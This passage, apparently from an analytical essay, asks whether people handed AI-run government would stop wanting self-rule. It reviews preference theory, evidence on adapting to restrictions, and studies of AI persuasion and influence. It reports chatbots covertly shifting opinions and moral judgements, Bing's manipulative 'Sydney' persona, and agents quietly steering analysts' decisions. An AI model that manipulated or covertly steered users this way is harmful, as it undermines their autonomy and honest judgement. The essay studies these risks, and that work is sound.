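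But the table shows that they could still remove the want. That would end her frustration, which on this view is all that giving her the vote could have achieved. In practice, removing the want might even prevent more frustration, because elections leave many people who care about self-government without the government they wanted. A population that does not care about self-government has no such disappointments. If the two populations are equally comfortable, an antifrustrationist who looks only at the wants people have at the time has to prefer the second.

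An antifrustrationist can avoid this by also counting the founder's earlier wish to have a vote in later years, which remains unfulfilled after the founder stops wanting one. Antifrustrationism does not settle whether such earlier wishes should count.

If only preferences matter, the same reasoning implies that a world without anyone in it is as good as a world of people who have everything they want, because neither contains a frustrated preference. It also implies that the empty world is better than one in which a single want goes unmet. Many people find these conclusions harder to accept than a small benefit to Kate. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing future suffering, lists eight published critiques of antifrustrationism and treats the best reply to them as an open question.

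### Are attachments replaceable?

Michael St. Jules tries to explain what is wrong with replacing people's preferences while still holding that their own attitudes determine what is good for them. He starts from a case the philosopher Richard Arneson described about himself. Arneson is married to Sam, is committed to his family and friends, and loves philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would painlessly replace all these attachments with other tastes. In St. Jules's variant, Arneson would leave Sam and spend his days happily reading about science. He would be more satisfied by every general measure, including his judgement of his life as a whole. Unlike someone in an experience machine, he would have no false beliefs.

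Arneson does not want the pill. St. Jules thinks that taking it would be worse for Arneson, however large the gain, because the gain consists in satisfying attitudes that the pill would create. If Arneson refuses, nobody has ignored those attitudes, because they never exist, whereas forcing the pill on him would ignore attitudes he really has. St. Jules allows that the pill could be a good choice for someone who cares more about being satisfied than about Sam or philosophy.

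People are often wrong about what is good for them, and Arneson might be too. A teenager who refuses to save money neglects wants she will have later, and we can reasonably tell her so. St. Jules replies that Arneson isn't neglecting any such future wants. The teenager will want money later whatever she does now, but Arneson will acquire the new tastes only if he takes the pill.

Other critics accept that the pill would be better for Arneson but say forcing it on him is still wrong, because he has not consented or because a society that allowed such things would lose people's trust. St. Jules thinks the point about trust is sound in practice. But if the change benefited Arneson, it would be strange to forbid it for his sake. A rule that only forbids me to manipulate him also gives me no reason to stop someone else from doing it.

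Instead, we might be unable to compare Arneson's welfare before and after such a large change. Arneson says that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should be neither glad nor sorry for the friend's sake. St. Jules objects that we would then have no reason to prevent the accident either. He is right that this is hard to accept, since most people would knock the pill out of their friend's hand.

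A pill that changes everything at once may replace the man who takes it with another person. This is much less plausible for a single change, even an important one. People fall in and out of love without becoming somebody else, and the founder who stops caring about votes is surely still the same woman.

Dale Dorsey denies that adaptation in itself makes a preference defective, but he thinks it matters how a want comes to be satisfied. He imagines Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and would pass the last tests if she took them. She could instead take a pill that would make her just as satisfied to remain a pilot. Dorsey holds that she owes it to herself to become an astronaut. The case is useful because nothing else is wrong with the pill, which nobody forces on Faith and which she would not regret taking.

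### What would rule the change out?

A preference theorist who agrees about Faith needs to add something to her theory. The simplest addition Zinke considers is a principle that we should satisfy people's actual preferences and change them only if they can't be satisfied. This principle allows Ann's parents to interest her in painting but rules out putting anyone in the machine.

The exception for impossible wants is dangerous in the founders' case. While people still run their own institutions, the principle protects their want for self-direction. Once AI systems do all the work and nobody else knows how to do it, that want may be as unrealistic as Ann's singing career, and the same principle would imply that people should be helped to get over it. Someone could then make a want permissible to remove by making it impossible to satisfy. To prevent this, the exception would have to depend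 also on why the want became impossible to satisfy.

Zinke's more basic worry is that if satisfying preferences is the only good, there is no reason to favour the preferences people already have. One could reply that people should shape their own wants, or that their wants are part of who they are. Both are good reasons, but they imply that autonomy or identity is valuable whether or not anybody wants it, which a pure preference theorist denies. A preference theorist who accepted either reason could no longer object that defenders of objective goods impose ideals on people.

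St. Jules hopes to avoid that drawback by changing which preferences count. On what he calls preference-affecting views, satisfying preferences is good, but creating new preferences and satisfying them is not. The strictest of these views count only the preferences that exist now, or only those that will exist whatever we choose. Arneson already loves Sam when he makes the choice, whichever option he takes, while his passion for reading science depends on the pill. The protection therefore comes from what he now wants for his future.

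Applied across generations, the second of these rules would strongly favour the founders. They want human self-direction whichever institutions their heirs get. The heirs' attitude to self-direction depends on which institutions are chosen, so it would not count in the choice, even if there were a hundred heirs for every founder and all of them would be miserable under elections. Some preference-affecting views are milder and count the frustration of wants that depend on the choice, though not their satisfaction. Bykvist argues in *Changing preferences* that excluding preferences because they depend on what the agent does lacks normative appeal and does not fit consequentialism. The heirs' wants will be as real to them as the founders' are now, and the fact that the heirs could have been raised to want something else is a poor reason for ignoring them.

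These views also have trouble with ordinary upbringing. Parents give their children interests they would not otherwise have had, and most people think this benefits the children. St. Jules replies that children are already disposed to enjoy some things more than others, and that new interests usually help them get other things they want, such as friends. This reply accounts for much of what parents do, but it could also account for much of what the heirs' institutions do, if people raised under them were equally disposed to enjoy a life without politics.

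One compromise is to count newly created satisfactions but give existing preferences extra weight. A very large gain would then justify overriding what somebody wants now, but a small one would not. St. Jules rejects this as still imposing too much on people. The compromise also protects the founders less than it seems to. In the invented figures from the start, the founders lose 6 points under AI direction, and each generation of heirs is 1 point more satisfied than heirs under human direction would have been. If the founders' loss counts ten times over, sixty generations of heirs would cancel it, which takes fifteen hundred years at twenty-five years per generation.

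## Do people stop wanting a say when institutions take it away?

The heirs are content only because the example was written that way. Evidence on whether real people would lose interest in governing themselves comes from psychology and economics. Psychologists can isolate causes fairly well, but they mostly study mild restrictions over minutes or days. Economists compare whole political systems over decades, which makes causes much harder to identify.

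### Fighting a restriction or making peace with it

Psychologists have long held two conflicting theories about how people respond to losing a freedom. According to reactance theory, they want it more. In a 1966 experiment, participants rated a record as much more desirable once they learned that they could not choose it as a gift. Research on rationalisation suggests instead that people look for the good side of the new situation and care less about what they lost, which is close to what Elster calls sour grapes.

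Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people's reaction to a restriction depends on whether it is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent. They noticed that experiments on rationalisation had mostly used events that had already happened or were sure to happen. In the experiments on reactance, people could usually get round the restriction. For example, someone who could not have the record as a gift could still buy it in a shop.

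In their first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. Another group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The remaining students read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the control group, students who read that the law was certain liked the lower limits more (a standardised effect of 0.26), while those who read that it was only likely liked them less (−0.18, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). The effects were larger among frequent drivers (0.41 and −0.40), and students who seldom drove showed neither reaction.

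The second experiment is closer to the founders' situation, because it measured how much people valued the freedom itself. Laurin and her co-authors had 258 American adults read about the dangers of using a phone while driving, and told most of them about a planned ban, either in the United States or in India. Those who expected a certain ban at home cared less about using a phone at the wheel than those who had read of no ban. Those told that officials might still vote the US ban down cared more, even when the chance of that was quite small. People might reasonably infer that a ban nobody opposes is probably a good idea, but they could have inferred the same from a ban in India, which made no significant difference.

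These experiments were small, with roughly 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, and only about half of the findings held up in large projects that repeated social-science studies from those years. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that people would rationalise everything. If the American government announced that it would arrange all marriages, probably nobody would come to accept the policy just because it was certain. Many founders might feel the same about losing self-government.

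If the theory is right, founders would resist while the outcome seemed undecided and start to accept it once it seemed settled. With gradual disempowerment, that moment may never come, because no one has to announce that people are losing anything. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when their minds were too busy to dwell on it. A city that hands over one office at a time, and gets a better service each time, might therefore meet very little reactance.

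### Just before and just after a change

Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, looked for the same process outside the laboratory by surveying people in the days before and after three real changes. She expected people to rationalise a change more once it took effect, even if they had known for months that it was coming. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports her sample sizes.

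When San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles, 50 residents surveyed the week after the ban took effect viewed it more favourably than 29 surveyed just before. This is weak evidence by itself, because the samples are tiny and contain different people.

Before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios began in Ontario, Laurin asked smokers how much of their smoking they did in those places. She asked 127 of them again shortly before the ban and another 121 shortly after it. Only the second group lowered their estimates of how much they used to smoke there, apparently because they had persuaded themselves that they were losing little. In Elster's terms, this is closer to wishful thinking than to sour grapes, since they changed a belief about their own past.

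In the largest study, whose design and analysis she registered in advance, Laurin surveyed the same 621 Americans in early December 2016, in mid-January, and in the three days after Donald Trump's first inauguration. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many people had become more positive about him as had become more negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018) reports the same pattern among people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. They seem unlikely to have learned anything in those few days that would make them more favourable.

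But people can feel better about a change and still oppose it. Many of the Americans who warmed slightly to the new president in January 2017 must have voted against him at the next opportunity. And none of these changes took away anyone's vote. Laurin's results make it plausible that founders would feel somewhat better about AI administrators in the week after the handover than in the week before, but they don't show whether the founders would stop wanting to reverse it.

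### The dispute over choice

For half a century, the best-known evidence that preferences adapt to circumstances came from experiments on choice. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the design in 1956. Participants rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, then rate them all again. They usually rate the chosen item higher the second time and the rejected one lower. Psychologists took this as proof that choosing changes preferences. They reasoned that people feel uncomfortable about turning down something attractive, and relieve the discomfort by deciding it was less attractive. If that is right, a generation that voted to hand over government would come to like the handover more simply because they had chosen it.

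Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the design can produce this result even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman rates two albums 7 out of 10, but her ratings are imprecise and she really likes one at about 6 and the other at about 8. She will probably choose the one she likes better, and when she rates them again, her ratings will probably be closer to 6 and 8. The gap between her ratings grows, as Brehm would predict, but she likes each album as much as before, and her choice only reflected a difference that her first ratings had missed.

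The same mistake is easier to see in an experiment by other researchers with four-year-olds and monkeys. A child chose between two of three equally rated items, A and B, and then between the rejected item and C. If the child picked A over B, only three of the six possible orders of preference remain likely: ABC, ACB and CAB. C beats B in two of those three, so a child whose preferences had not changed should pick B only about a third of the time. The researchers expected such a child to pick B half the time. The children picked it 37 per cent of the time, and the researchers took this as a sign that rejecting B had made them like it less.

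Chen and Risen then measured the size of the problem. Eighty students ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made the choice before the second ranking, as in Brehm's design. The others made it afterward, so it could not have affected their rankings. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, and the difference was not significant. Most of the apparent effect of choosing therefore also appeared in students who had not yet chosen.

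They also offered a theorem that the design always produces a false effect of this kind under a few natural assumptions. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, disproved it with a model that meets the assumptions but can yield the opposite effect. They agree that the design is flawed, but because the error need not always run in one direction, they think the consistent results of the older experiments still provide some evidence.

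Later experiments avoided the flaw. Some copied Chen and Risen's comparison group. In others, people believed they had made a choice that the experimenter had made for them, so the choice could not reveal what they liked. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, pooled four experiments without the flaw and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of studies that had it. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, found an average of 0.40 across 43 corrected experiments with 2,191 participants. They found no sign that journals had inflated the figure by publishing only positive results.

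The effect does not appear in every study. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, offered people in Britain lotteries for real money. They first paired a lottery at random with one that was plainly better or plainly worse, which in effect determined whether a participant rejected or chose it. They later paired the same lottery with a new one that had different advantages. Participants chose it about equally often whether they had earlier chosen or rejected it. Because the first choice was obvious, it gave people little to feel uncomfortable about, so the result leaves open whether hard choices change what people want.

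A related classic experiment has replicated less well. People who write an essay against their own opinion are expected to move towards the essay's position, especially if they feel that they wrote it freely. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and many others, 2024) found that their attitudes did move, compared with those of people who wrote on a neutral topic, but that whether they had felt free made no significant difference.

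Choosing something probably makes people like it a little more. This applies to founders who agreed to the handover, but it does not explain why their great-grandchildren, who had no part in that choice, are content.

### East Germany after the Wall

To learn how a political system affects what people want, economists need two similar populations that lived under different systems for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Germany comes close because the victorious powers divided it after 1945, and the East spent over forty years under communist rule before the country reunited in 1990. East and West Germans have lived under the same national institutions since then, so their years apart are an obvious possible explanation for any remaining differences in what they want.

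*Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (2005), a study by the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, found that East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after allowing for the fact that some people have more to gain from such policies. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2005), the economists note that people could instead have reacted to 45 years of dictatorship by turning strongly against it. East German attitudes were moving towards West German ones, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the gap would take one to two generations to close.

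Some of the gap may reflect who stayed in the East. Several million people left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control had the most reason to go. It is also unclear how the regime had its effect. Habit is one possibility. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* mentions another, indoctrination, since East German schools taught the virtues of communism. The difference would matter to Colburn, who objects to covert influence.

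The gap has lasted longer than the first estimate suggested. Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar, in *good bye lenin revisited*, still found it 27 years after reunification, and it was closing considerably more slowly than before. Even people born after 1990 showed traces of it, which suggests that parents pass such preferences on to their children. If the same happens in the running example, it would work in the founders' favour for a while, because their children and perhaps grandchildren would still want human self-direction to some degree, whatever their institutions taught.

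But these surveys measured views on what the state should do, not on who should control it. Forty years had made East Germans fonder of a protective state, but they still wanted a say in how it was run. In the autumn of 1989, hundreds of thousands of them demonstrated for free elections. When the first one was held in March 1990, more than nine in ten voters turned out, most of whom had never voted in a free national election before.

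The timing of the Leipzig protests fits the experiments on restrictions. Laurin and colleagues, writing during the Arab uprisings of 2011, suggested that citizens rationalise a regime while it seems permanent and turn against it once they see similar regimes fall. By the time the crowds gathered in Leipzig, Poland already had a prime minister from outside the communist party.

### Years lived under democracy

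Two large studies directly examine support for democracy. *On the Endogeneity of Political Preferences* (Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Matthias Schündeln, 2015) examines whether people support democracy more the longer they have lived under it, using about 380,000 survey responses from 104 countries between 1994 and 2013.

The two economists compared people in the same country and the same year who had lived under democracy for different lengths of time. They did not simply compare countries, because a country may be democratic because its people always wanted democracy. Older people have usually lived longer under any system, so the effect of experience also had to be separated from the effect of age. This is possible because the gap in experience between old and young varies by country. A sixty-year-old has lived under democracy forty years longer than a twenty-year-old in a country that has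 been democratic for a century, but both have had ten years of it where democracy arrived ten years ago. If support rises more steeply with age in the older democracy, age alone cannot explain the difference.

They found that support grows with experience of democracy, though slowly. About eight and a half more years of democracy raise a person's support as much as having secondary rather than only primary schooling.

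Daron Acemoglu and colleagues made a similar comparison between age groups within more than 110 countries in *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*. They found that people who had lived longer under democracy supported it more, but nearly all of this effect came from democracies that performed well, with economic growth, peace, little corruption and good public services.

The study's evidence concerns democracies, and people in a successful democracy get prosperity and a say together. It therefore doesn't show whether they would be as loyal to a system that gave them prosperity without a say. A defender of AI-run institutions could argue that people come to support whatever system serves them well, so competent AI administrators should win the same loyalty, but that goes further than the evidence. The study does suggest that bad government can weaken people's desire to govern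 themselves. If human governments perform badly in the years before a handover, the last founders may not want self-direction very much themselves.

### People who went on wanting it

Many people have still wanted a say after generations without one. From 1890, officials in Mississippi used poll taxes and literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. At the start of 1965, only about 7 per cent of those old enough to vote were registered. By 1967, two years after the Voting Rights Act, about 60 per cent were. Few of the new registrants had ever voted, and in many families their parents had not either.

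British women who campaigned for the parliamentary vote before the First World War were asking for something that neither they nor their mothers had ever had. Like the heirs, they had no earlier desire for exclusion to frustrate. The same exclusion also produced the opposite attitude, as Elster might have predicted, and thousands of women joined a league founded in 1908 to oppose votes for women.

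These cases show that exclusion does not always extinguish the desire for a say, but they are less help in judging how often it does. People who stop caring who governs them start no movement and leave historians little to write about, so the record will overrepresent those who kept caring. The excluded groups also had advantages that the heirs would lack. Black Mississippians and British women lived alongside people who voted, and could see what they were missing. They had grievances that their rulers would not remedy, and churches or societies in which to share them. The heirs have no such grievances, and no human voters to compare themselves with unless a neighbouring society still governs itself.

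### Why nobody has studied the heirs' case

The evidence suggests that experience changes what people want from government, but slowly and only partly. Opinions about what the state should do shift with the system people live under, and the change can last for decades after that system ends. The desire for a say has been more persistent, at least where people could see others who had one. So founders are unlikely to lose interest in having a say within a few years of a handover. It is quite possible that their successors' interest would fade over several generations if they saw no alternative, but no existing study can confirm this or rule it out.

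This question is hard to test over long periods. National opinion surveys began only in the 1930s, so no series covers more than about three generations. Dictatorships rarely allowed honest surveys, and people who live under a ruler they cannot remove may have good reason to tell an interviewer that they are satisfied.

The larger obstacle is that few governments that shut their people out for generations have been both kind and competent. The closest modern example may be Liechtenstein, where voters increased the powers of their ruling prince in 2003 and refused to curb his veto in 2012. But they did so by referendum, in a country with an elected parliament, and they kept the right to abolish the monarchy. They are therefore closer to a generation that chooses to hand over power than to later generations who were never asked.

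Human rulers have also always needed the people they ruled, as Kulveit and his co-authors stress. This regularly reminded people that they had some power. A government run by AI systems might need nothing from its citizens, and data from Leipzig or Mississippi can't show how long people would keep wanting a say under such a government.

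## How might AI change what people want, and has it begun?

Culture has always depended on people, because an idea that nobody believed or repeated would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end this dependence, and that culture might then stop serving the people who live in it. They use "culture" to mean beliefs, values and practices as well as art and media, so their argument covers what people want. It does not require anyone to change those wants on purpose.

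### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and his co-authors borrow from evolutionary theory to describe how ideas compete for followers and survive when people pass them on. A recipe or a way of settling quarrels spreads partly because the people who adopt it do well. Harmful ideas spread too, because they appeal to people's weaknesses or because people are forced to take part. But a community ruined by an idea cannot go on spreading it, which has limited the damage.

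Printing and film changed how ideas travelled, but people still had to write the books and watch the films. AI systems can now write stories, choose who sees them and discuss them with readers. If they came to do most of this work, ideas that AI systems easily understand and repeat would have an advantage.

In a small example from early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney. Nobody planned this, although people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining.

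Small biases could have large effects over a few generations. Suppose children's stories contain two ideas about government equally often, "govern yourselves" and "leave it to whoever does it best", but AI storytellers slightly favour the second, perhaps because a tale about a wise assistant is easier to write than one about a quarrelsome town meeting. If the ratio of the second idea to the first grows by 5 per cent a year, the second will be more than eleven times as common after fifty years. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out any resistance to the trend. Parents who noticed it might well look for other stories.

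Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI systems could try out new ideas and styles much faster than people can, and keep whatever holds attention best. Societies took years to learn how to deal with spam and online radicalisation, and they might have less time to learn how to deal with new problems of this kind.

AI systems could change what people want long before ideas could spread without appealing to people, which would require AI systems to consume culture as well as produce it. While people are still the audience, ideas must appeal to them, but many ideas do, and it is enough for AI systems to influence which ones people encounter. People also have reasons to keep listening, since an AI companion can offer more patience and affection than many of them get from anyone else.

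Kulveit and his co-authors grant that culture has always shaped what people want. The modern Western belief that freedom is central to a good life would have made little sense to many earlier societies. If one culture produced the founders' love of self-direction, it is not obvious what would be wrong with another culture replacing it. They reply that we can still judge how well a culture serves human welfare. A strict preference theorist cannot give this reply without first deciding whether the founders' or the heirs' preferences define welfare.

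### Would anyone notice?

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that people may not notice this kind of loss, because they judge their culture by standards they learned from it, and those standards may change along with the culture. By contrast, people notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering. Boycotts, public consultations and elections will not correct a loss that people don't notice, because they work only if somebody is unhappy.

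Sahoo uses "memetic capture" to mean a process in which AI systems take over the making, selecting and discussing of culture until it no longer mainly serves people, and people can no longer tell whether it does. Because the failure to notice is part of the definition, the definition is not evidence that a real change in culture would go unnoticed.

There are reasons to doubt that later generations would forget what had been lost. A change that takes several generations would begin while the founders were alive, and they would probably complain. They would also leave behind constitutions, novels and films of election nights. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future of human culture to that of Indigenous cultures in North America, which are flourishing in some ways but have little influence in the states around them. Many Indigenous people know well what earlier generations lost. However,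 outsiders took much of it openly and by force, and people remember that as a wrong more easily than they would a slow change that everyone found convenient.

Records also do little to make people care about what they describe. A modern reader can understand why medieval Christians dreaded dying without a priest and still not want one herself. The heirs might likewise learn from the founders' speeches that people had once wanted to govern themselves, but not think of the change as a loss. Sahoo's argument is therefore more convincing about what people would feel than about what they could know.

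On the preference view, the heirs may then have lost nothing, unless the founders' preferences still count. Sahoo avoids this problem by judging culture by "genuine human flourishing", which does not depend on what people want at the time.

The argument is also easy to misuse. If captured people would feel content, no amount of contentment could show that a culture was working well. Barnes made a similar complaint about people who explain away disabled people's contentment. It is safer to look at how a culture works, for example at how many of the stories people read were written by other people.

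### Opinions, habits and basic wants

An AI system can change a person's opinions and habits without changing what she cares about. Suppose a chatbot changes a founder's opinion about buses by persuading her that an AI administrator would run them better than the city council. If she then starts asking the administrator about everything and stops going to council meetings, she has also formed a new habit, but she may still want people to be in charge of their society. If she stops wanting that for its own sake, she has lost a basic want.

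The heirs lack the founders' basic want, so evidence about opinions and habits is only indirectly relevant to their case. Psychologists come closest to measuring basic wants when they study values, which are goals that matter to a person across many situations. Most experiments on AI influence have measured opinions rather than values.

### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

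The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, were paid for research time and could win cash bonuses. Afterwards, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool and tried again. The tool let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. AI still did better, as the table shows.

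| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI seems to have won mainly by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it was limited to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This looks like a change in people's beliefs about the policies, including some mistaken beliefs, rather than in what they wanted from life.

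AI also changed what people did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 people again, a median of ten months after the conversations on policy, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

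People in these experiments had also agreed to a conversation in which someone would argue with them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The others had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

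Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an argument.

This is the best evidence so far against the fear that chatbots are quietly changing people's minds. It is weaker evidence about the heirs, because most people probably do not discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often, whereas a child might meet the same assumptions about government in lessons, stories and conversations every day for years. We can't estimate the effect of those years by multiplying the result, since one point every eight weeks would add up to 130 points over twenty years, which is impossible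 on a 100-point scale. Some of the effect would also fade, as it did in Britain.

AI may be better at weakening convictions than at strengthening them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI system tried to weaken or strengthen people's views in personalised conversations about issues such as housing and immigration. People became less confident in their views, and the effect lasted up to 21 days, but the system did not manage to strengthen anyone's views. The heirs' indifference would be a weakened conviction of this kind, although losing confidence in an opinion about housing is a much smaller change than ceasing to care who governs.

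Outside experiments, there is little sign of mass persuasion by AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these systems, but finds no evidence that anyone has used them with much effect. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion, and counts shaping preferences as a form of persuasion. Both look for directed influence, so they could miss the cultural drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which would happen without a campaign.

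### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how people use AI in their own lives by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the study's four authors were at Anthropic when they wrote it, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant would distort her beliefs if it convinced her that the forest is only scrubland. It would distort her value judgement if it pressured her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs ahead of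 the environment, and her action if it wrote a public comment for her that does not say what she thinks.

A change of behaviour or the loss of a skill is not by itself disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she uses satellite navigation is not disempowered. Deferring to somebody is not necessarily a problem either, since children reasonably defer to their parents.

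The researchers could seldom tell a user's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. For example, a user who repeatedly asks Claude whether she is a good person gives it an opportunity to replace her judgement with its own, whether or not it does so. Claude did most of the rating, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

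About one in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

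In the conversations where value judgements were at risk, users typically asked Claude for a moral verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative. Claude often gave a confident answer, and users seldom disputed it. Where actions were at risk, Claude often wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, and users appeared to send them unchanged.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, and found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent a message Claude had written, regretted it at once and said it had not sounded like them. The researchers found no distorted value judgements in this sample, but they could detect one only if the user came to regret it and said so in the same conversation, so we can infer little from this about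 how often such distortion happens.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs were also rated above average, but those with signs of distorted actions or value judgements, which often included regret, were rated much lower. People may like having their views confirmed, or they may sincerely prefer to leave some decisions to an assistant.

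Potential distortion also rose in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. New models may have contributed, but users may also have grown more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

These data can't show that Claude changed anyone's values. They cover only one company's assistant, and because they treat each conversation separately, they don't show what a user valued a year earlier or did the next day. The study's definition of disempowerment also leaves out the heirs. It compares a person's judgements with her own values, so an heir who sincerely values AI direction and judges accordingly does not count as disempowered, however she came to value it. The study is better suited to the founders, who still have values that an assistant could lead them to act against.

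### New habits

The best evidence of a changed habit comes from a study of emotional support. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a person or an AI system, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. People rated AI's support as better than a human's only if they had preferred AI. But even those who had preferred a person were more willing to choose AI next time if they had talked to it.

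In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI system for five minutes a day over 28 days. Those who talked about personal matters came to prefer AI more, and other people less, for personal conversations, while those who kept to impersonal subjects did not.

This may be ordinary learning. Many participants in the experiments expected a human listener to be more judgemental than AI, and someone who wants to talk without being judged may find that AI suits her better than she expected. She still wants the same thing but has found another way to get it. But people who talk to each other less may also get less practice at it and eventually value it less. A 28-day study is too short to show whether that happens.

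Delegating decisions can also become a habit. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 data analysis specialists to work with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Several steps had two reasonable options, and without the specialists knowing, a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. On the analytical choices, they followed the agent 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

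Afterwards, more than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. This is a small-scale version of the concealment that Sahoo describes, because the specialists gave reasons that seemed to be theirs without seeing how much the agent had influenced them. But the study covered technical choices in a single task, where people may have had no strong preference to begin with.

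In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) expects delegation to spread even if AI acts entirely in people's interests. He argues that once an AI system reliably makes better choices than a person does, she gets worse results by deciding for herself, so she stops. She then loses the ability to decide well, which gives her another reason to delegate. Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a guardian manages the affairs of someone who cannot manage them herself. He offers an argument rather than evidence, and people can lose a skill without losing the wish to use it, as with the many people who can no longer drive but still want to.

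### Have basic values changed?

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. The participants then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed for the cases that participants discussed with a neutral chatbot.

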